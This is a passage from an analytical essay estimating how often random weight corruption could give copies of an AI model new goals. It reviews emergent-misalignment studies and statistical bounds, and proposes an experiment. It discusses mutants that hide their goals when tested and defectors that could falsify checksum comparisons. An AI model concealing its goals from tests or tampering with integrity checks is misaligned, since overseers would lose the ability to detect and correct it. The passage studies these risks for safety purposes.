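The steering results complicate that comparison, because deception and power seeking were unusually easy to strengthen. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, bullet points were the only style that simple steering produced almost as well as a trained shift did, and the only style that random noise ever produced. If deception resembles bullet points in this respect, random noise might produce it too. The pattern is only suggestive, because noise also produced two copying behaviours that simple steering mostly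 did not.

Chat training could also widen the regions. Gröger and colleagues followed ten behaviours through the training of OLMo-2-7B. They tested a grid of shifts around the trained ones and measured the share that kept at least half of the best result. This share rose from 13% early in training to 40% at the end of pre-training and about 80% after chat training. Finished chat models may therefore be easier to push into other characters than half-trained models.

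### Random pushes and misalignment

Two experiments tested whether random pushes make a model misaligned. The first used Nadaf's random pattern. The second, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), used a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. The researchers randomly drew 50 of the 200 features that had shifted most in each of three models and strengthened them to various degrees. They compared the results with those for features chosen for their meaning. The table gives the highest share of coherent, misaligned answers at any strength, averaged over features.

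| Model | Random features | Chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen | 0.20% | 3.28% |

The random features came from a group that had already shifted strongly, so features drawn from the whole model might have even less effect. These results are the best direct evidence that random pushes seldom produce coherent misalignment. But 50 features per model are too few to detect a one-in-a-million chance, and weight noise pushes on all the features at once.

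A single large bit flip can also produce a kind of push. If the damaged weight multiplies an input that is about the same for every token, the flip adds roughly the same amount to one output every time. This push can point within 50 degrees of a trained shift only if at least 41% of the shift's squared length lies in that one output. A shift spread evenly over 1,536 outputs has 0.07% in each. One flip could therefore resemble a trained shift only if the behaviour depended heavily on a single output.

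Deliberate searches have found small sets of bit flips that change a model's safety behaviour while leaving its capability largely intact. This shows that such mutations exist, but not how often they occur by chance.

### Misalignment after narrow training

Narrow training shows that a small coordinated change can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On unrelated questions, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. According to Nadaf, they gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a longer list of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

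If broad misalignment lies a short distance from a normal model, random changes might sometimes reach it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject, and that the broad version is more stable. To look for a way to avoid broad misalignment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule taught the model the advice equally well while leaving it clearly better behaved on other questions.

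This suggests that the broadly misaligned region is wide, which would weaken the case for rarity. However, training can easily reach even a small region because it follows the slope of the error at every step, while random corruption would usually miss it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends closely on the training data. They used the intact model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, more distant questions got less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the share of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

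They also found no single direction for misalignment. In a 32-billion-weight OLMo model, the direction after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one after training on risky financial advice, with an average cosine of 0.77. The medical-advice direction was practically unrelated to the insecure-code direction, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

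These results partly support the claim that coherent goal change is rare, because random noise contains no harmful examples, which seem to determine where the misbehaviour appears. But they also show that several unrelated directions lead to misalignment, so noise has more ways to produce it.

The effect is also less robust than the first reports suggested. Rao and colleagues trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment and protect the model against later risky training. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky training made the model misaligned again. Sudden turns in the weights during training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

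Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in the models' answers either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the supposedly harmless educational version.

Even a successfully misaligned model is far from being a defector. In most of these experiments, it still gives normal answers more than half the time. The tests consist of short questions, so they don't show whether the model favours the same outcomes across situations or works towards them in long tasks. If training on thousands of harmful examples often fails to produce a consistent new goal, random noise should produce one much less often. This is a reasonable inference, not a measurement, because nobody designed the training to produce a defector.

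### How much capability loss rules out

The premise about capability loss can hold only for random weight changes, because coordinated changes can alter behaviour without harming skills. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in two directions, one from training on insecure code and the other from training on secure code. The model stopped refusing requests after a much smaller move in the insecure direction, but it kept its general knowledge over about the same distance in both.

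For random noise, the coding scores of the same model give an idea of the room available.

| Noise scale σ | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The model can still write useful code at σ = 0.004, so noise of about that size must be enough to produce any new goal the model gains by chance while staying competent. The guaranteed share of lost refusals reaches 1 in 10,000 only at a σ of about 0.014, more than twice the level at which the model can no longer write working code. If the least favourable case were the true one, noise small enough to leave the model competent would not, in practice, reach a new goal at the same distance.

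The odds of reaching a new goal rise steeply with the amount of noise a model can tolerate. A goal 20σ away at σ = 0.001 is only 5σ away at σ = 0.004, and the chance of reaching it in a single direction rises from about 1 in 10⁸⁸ to 1 in 3.5 million. Chen and colleagues found that the stable region of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight one. A model with a wider stable region keeps its skills under larger changes to its weights. Competent mutants with changed goals could therefore be more common among larger models, unless the larger models' goals are also proportionally more robust.

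Some evidence suggests that dispositions are as stable as skills. Chen and colleagues published several noisy copies' answers to a request for help hacking a government database. The wording differed, but all of the copies refused. Nadaf looked for a flat direction, along which a model could drift into the reckless character without its ordinary behaviour getting worse, and found none. The error curved upwards about seven times as sharply along the directions that misaligned training had used as along random ones. A copy that drifted far in those directions would therefore probably get worse at other things too.

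For single bit flips, the argument depends little on capability loss. Most flips barely change the model, so it stays competent, and the few that change it greatly tend to produce garbled text. To create a coherent new goal, a flip would have to be strong enough to alter the model's behaviour everywhere, mild enough to spare its skills, and in one of the few places where changing a weight brings out a character the model has already learned. DeepSeek's occasional switch to Chinese suggests that a flip can meet these conditions when it changes the model's language, but no experiment has found a flip that does so for a goal.

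The argument gives good reason to expect far fewer goal-changed models than ruined ones, especially after single bit flips. It is weaker when noise affects all the weights, because a large model can then change a great deal and remain competent. It cannot set a numerical limit on how often goals change in either case, because nobody has measured how wide the goal-changed regions are or how many of them lie within the stable region.

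## Bounding the rate and applying it to a population of copies

The argument that random corruption rarely changes a model's goals doesn't include an estimate of how often it does. Testing random mutants could at least set an upper limit on the rate, even if all the tested mutants kept their original goals.

### What finding none in n trials proves

Suppose an experimenter tests n random mutants and finds none with changed goals. If a share q of all possible mutants were goal-changed, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 500 it is only 0.7%, so a rate as high as 1% would be hard to believe. The 95% upper limit U is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

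(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996, rounded up. For 500 trials, U is 0.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, and calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without one.

The 95% means that if many experimenters calculated limits this way, at least 95% of their limits would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6%, because that would also depend on how plausible each rate was beforehand. Finding no events also does not show that the risk is zero, a warning that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. As *Estimating the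 Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a sample of 500 will almost always contain no events whether the true rate is 1 in 10¹⁰ or 1 in 10²⁰, so it cannot distinguish between these rates.

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to experiments that find one or more goal-changed models. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer. One goal-changed model in 500 trials gives a limit of 0.95%, and two give 1.25%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that also sets a lower limit. This version splits the 5% between the two limits, so finding no goal-changed models in 500 trials gives a slightly higher upper limit of about 0.7%.

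These limits are exact only if the trials are independent, each has the same chance of an event, and the experimenter chose n in advance. Testing one mutant 500 times counts as one trial, because all the tests share a single mutation. An experimenter who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a different formula. The limits also apply only to the model, number format and kind of mutation tested.

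### Why 13 million injections set no limit on goal change

Sun and colleagues injected 13 million errors but scored only the answers. A model with a new aim can still solve a maths problem correctly, and they would have counted it as unharmed. Dividing 3 by 13 million, which gives about 1 in 4 million, therefore doesn't put a limit on the rate of goal change.

If a test detects a goal-changed model with probability s, the limit becomes roughly

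U ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n).

If s is 50%, 500 trials without a detection give a limit of 1.2%. As s approaches zero, the limit rises to 100%, so the trials no longer rule out any rate. Nobody knows s for tests scored only on answers, and it could be very close to zero.

The 99% confidence result for random directions has the same problem. Chen and colleagues calculated it with the Clopper–Pearson method, and 44 directions without a failure would be enough to support it. But they scored only responses to harmful requests, so the result doesn't limit how often new aims could appear.

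### Estimating rates too small to sample

Ruling out a rate of one in a billion by plain sampling would take 3 billion mutants. Researchers who study rare outputs of language models have found methods that take less computation, but nobody has yet applied them to corrupted weights.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steered a model towards harmful answers by altering its internal activity. They counted each harmful answer x with the weight

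p(x) ÷ q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives this answer and q(x) is the probability that the steered model does. The average weight estimates the original's rate of harmful answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires a reliable judge of harm and a steered model that can produce every answer the original can.

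For weight noise, an experimenter could sample around a known goal-changed model instead of around the original. If that model is 5σ from the original, a goal-changed copy at the centre of the new sample would count as only e^(−12.5), or about 4 millionths, of a copy. The estimate would probably be too low, because the sample would miss goal-changed models in other directions.

An estimated average can be badly wrong when it depends on very rare cases. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures how far a network can move in random directions before its behaviour changes, then uses these distances to estimate the volume of the region around it. The simple estimate is correct on average but almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Sampling more often from flat directions, where behaviour changes slowly, gave larger and therefore better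 estimates.

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event in stages. A chance of one in a billion equals nine successive chances of one in ten. The experimenter scores a population of samples by how close they are to the event, keeps the best tenth, replaces the rest with varied copies of the samples kept, and repeats. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often small language models choose a given token, for rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and compared the estimates with counts from about 4 billion random inputs. Splitting was less biased than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate the rarest events, but the errors from splitting varied more from token to token. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the token often found none and gave an estimate of zero.

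Parulekar and Liu had to approximate the distribution of the model's internal activity, which caused some of their errors. Weight noise avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses its distribution. But splitting also needs a score that rises gradually as the network moves toward a new goal. If new goals appear suddenly, splitting will miss them.

Experimenters could also extrapolate from milder cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each of several hundred prompts would produce a harmful output. They converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. An experimenter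 could similarly record how often each mutant acts against the original's aims and extrapolate to the worst mutant in a million. This assumes that defectors are extreme cases of the same trend, which may be false.

A search can also establish a minimum rate. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up their probabilities. This total cannot exceed the true rate. Similarly, if a model has 112 billion stored bits, one confirmed bit flip that creates a defector would prove that the rate for single flips is at least 1 in 112 billion, although failing to find one would prove very little.

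### The missing experiment

A direct experiment would start with one open model and one kind of mutation, such as a single random bit flip anywhere in the stored file, including the shared scales. The flip should stay in place during all the tests, as an inherited error would. Weight noise needs a separate experiment at each noise scale, because a limit for one kind of mutation doesn't apply to another.

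A quick screen would then remove mutants that can no longer do useful work. A few dozen short tasks in maths, coding and writing should identify most of them. The pass mark should be low, because a goal-changed model may score below the original, and a correct answer should count even if it is in French. Running the full tests on a random sample of the rejected mutants would show whether the screen was too strict.

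The survivors would take two kinds of goal test. In preference tests, they would choose between pairs of outcomes in many unrelated contexts. In long tasks, they would work as agents with opportunities to divert money or computing time, without being asked to do anything harmful. A mutant would count as goal-changed only if it favoured the same new outcomes across situations and took steps to bring them about.

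One bad action by a mutant is weak evidence of a new goal, because intact models sometimes misbehave too. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts with randomly sampled tokens. The original would therefore have to take the same tests hundreds of times for comparison.

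Suppose the threshold for suspicion is a score that the original exceeds in 1% of its runs. Among 3,000 mutants with unchanged goals, about 30 would exceed it by chance. Retesting those mutants twice on new tasks would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.003, if chance alone caused them. But a damaged mutant might exceed the threshold every time, so somebody would still have to examine what the remaining mutants were trying to do.

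The experimenter also needs to know how often the tests miss a goal-changed model. One way is to train some models to pursue new goals, hide them among the mutants, and count how many the testers find. It would also be useful to compare the random changes with deliberate ones of the same size, as Nadaf compared random patterns with a reckless character's activity pattern. If only the deliberate changes produce new goals, the tests can detect new goals and the random changes are less effective at producing them.

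The number of mutants needed depends on the rate to rule out and on how many goal-changed models the tests detect. The table assumes that the experiment finds none.

| Rate to rule out | Tests that detect all | Tests that detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 mutants | 600 mutants |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |

If each mutant took one GPU-hour to test, 25 GPUs could test 6,000 mutants in ten days. Testing 6 billion would take one GPU almost 700,000 years. Plain sampling can therefore show that goal change is uncommon, but for rates near one in a billion an experimenter would have to rely on the less certain methods.

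### Mutants that behave well when tested

A mutant that pursues its new goal only when it is not being tested would pass this experiment. The hidden models should therefore include some trained to behave this way. If the testers found none of them, s would be close to zero for concealed goals, and the experiment would bound only the rate of unconcealed goal changes.

The tests would be harder to recognise if they compared the mutant with the original on recorded jobs from real users, although a model might still detect a test from old dates or a website that no longer responds. Random corruption seems unlikely to create both a new goal and a habit of concealing it, but there are no data on how much rarer concealed goals would be than open ones.

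### How many defectors a population would produce

The expected number of new defectors per year is

copies × heritable errors per copy per year × share of errors that produce a defector.

A billion copies with one uncorrected heritable error per thousand copies a year would produce a million mutants a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such an error rate.

| Share of mutants that are defectors | New defectors per year |
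|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001, or one per thousand years |

The figure of 6,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast. It is the highest number consistent with finding no goal-changed model in 500 trials, assuming perfect tests. The reasons to expect a low rate make the lower rows of the table more likely, but they aren't enough to determine which row is right.

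The number of defectors at any moment also depends on how quickly operators replace them. If 6,000 appear each year and each lasts a month, there are about 500 at a time. This is similar to mutation–selection balance in biology, where new harmful mutations appear as fast as selection removes them. Copying makes the problem worse. If an error in one file creates a defector and a thousand machines load that file, a thousand defectors with the same goal appear together.

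Removing broken copies raises the share of defectors among the copies that remain, although the number of defectors stays the same. Suppose 4% of the million mutants are broken and 6,000 are defectors. Screening out the broken ones leaves 960,000 mutants, and the share of defectors rises from 0.6% to 0.63%. If a harsher kind of mutation broke 90% of the million but still produced 6,000 defectors, they would make up 6% of the 100,000 working mutants. An operator could therefore see the share of defectors among working mutants rise about tenfold with no increase in their number.

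### Comparing checksums

An operator can use checksums to find mutants without testing their behaviour. A checksum is a short number calculated from every bit of a file. The operator records the checksum of the good file and later compares each copy's checksum with it. With SHA-256, a common method that produces a 256-bit number, an accidental error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the checksum unchanged.

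The comparison detects a harmless change to the last bit of a weight as reliably as a change that creates a defector. Nobody has to define a goal or design a test that the model can't recognise. But the computer that makes the comparison must be outside the model's control, or a defector could falsify the result.

The mutational spectrum matters only for errors that escape this check. An error may occur before anyone calculates the first checksum, which then matches the corrupted file. A machine may load a good file, corrupt the weights in memory, and save them as a new version. Further training and compression change the file on purpose, so the old checksum no longer applies and an accidental error during the process can go unnoticed. Some operators may also never compare checksums.

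If checks removed all but one in a thousand of the million mutants, 1,000 would remain each year. At the 0.6% limit, only six of them would be defectors. Improving the checks a thousandfold reduces the number of defectors as much as making mutations a thousand times less likely to produce one, and is much easier.

### Preserving goals for a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions change as their leaders die and successors reinterpret the rules. AI systems could store complex values digitally, correct any errors, and keep copies in so many places that only a worldwide disaster could destroy them all. An institution with no military or economic rivals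 could then last until it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources. They argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

An author's reply to a reader estimates how much storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a billion years. The estimate assumes that about 1.5 of every 100 billion bits in ordinary computer memory flip each day. Each bit is stored N times, and once a day a computer resets all N copies to the majority value. With N = 3, an error becomes permanent only if two of the three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3p², where p is the daily flip rate. With N = 5, three must flip, and the probability is about 10p³. The last column below applies the same calculation to a 16-bit model with 7 billion weights.

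| Copies of each bit | Chance that one bit stays correct | Expected errors in a petabyte | Expected errors in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | nearly every bit flips at least once | nearly every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | 99.99999998% | 2 million | 28 |
| 5 | practically 100% | 0.0001 | about 1 in a billion |

To guard against fires, earthquakes and accidental deletion, the estimate also places a complete set at each of five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and is restored within a day, the chance that at least one set survives the billion years is 99.96%. Storing one petabyte of data this way takes 25 petabytes.

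At the memory error rate, a copy of the 7-billion-weight model would suffer about 1.7 flips a day, or 600 a year, without correction. The supply calculation's figure of one lasting error per thousand copies a year therefore assumes that all but about one flip in 600,000 is corrected or disappears when the machine reloads the file.

### Objections to the lock-in argument

The storage estimate assumes that copies fail independently, but a fault in the voting software or a bad update sent to all five sites could damage all of them at once. Somebody must also keep replacing the equipment, because a disk left alone for a billion years would lose its magnetism.

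*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that imperfect parts make runaway errors possible in any machine that copies itself, which could explain why self-copying probes have not filled the galaxy. This argument is stronger for factories and robot bodies than for files. A commenter on *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* replies that error-correcting codes can make digital copying almost perfect with little overhead, and that self-copying robots do not need random mutations to improve. A probe could check its software exactly, but it would still have to make its physical parts accurately enough to run that software and build the next probe.

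More seriously, preserving a file does not necessarily preserve behaviour. A participant in the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* objects that error-correcting codes protect stored bits but not everything a system does with them. Two models with identical weights can act differently after reading different instructions or building up different memories. If a system keeps learning, its weights are supposed to change, and a checksum cannot be used to distinguish useful learning from a shift in its goals. Restoring an old file would undo the shift but also erase what the system had learned since.

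Perfect copies also share mistakes. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilisation of AIs that wants to create as much happiness as possible. One of them finds an argument for a supposedly more efficient way to do this, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that they all share. A majority vote would not help, because every copy would accept the argument. One of the paper's authors replies that the civilisation could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. It could also bar its AIs from doing anything that resembles ethics or philosophy, though the author thinks this would be a bad idea.

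The extra storage needed is a weaker objection. Storing everything 25 times would use 96% of a civilisation's storage for redundancy, which might put it at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. But it could protect only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of its decision-makers. The discussion also compares random errors to cancer. If these errors tended to split an institution into quarrelling factions, even an institution that didn't care about preserving its values would have a reason to prevent them.

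Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital error correction could preserve values indefinitely and asks how to break a harmful lock-in. One of its proposals is to add random noise to the weights of the AI in control. It expects this to make the AI less capable in most cases, which is a problem if the same AI also drives cars or runs other services that people need. The aim would be to weaken the AI's ability to control people without weakening its other abilities, but random noise cannot be directed at one ability.
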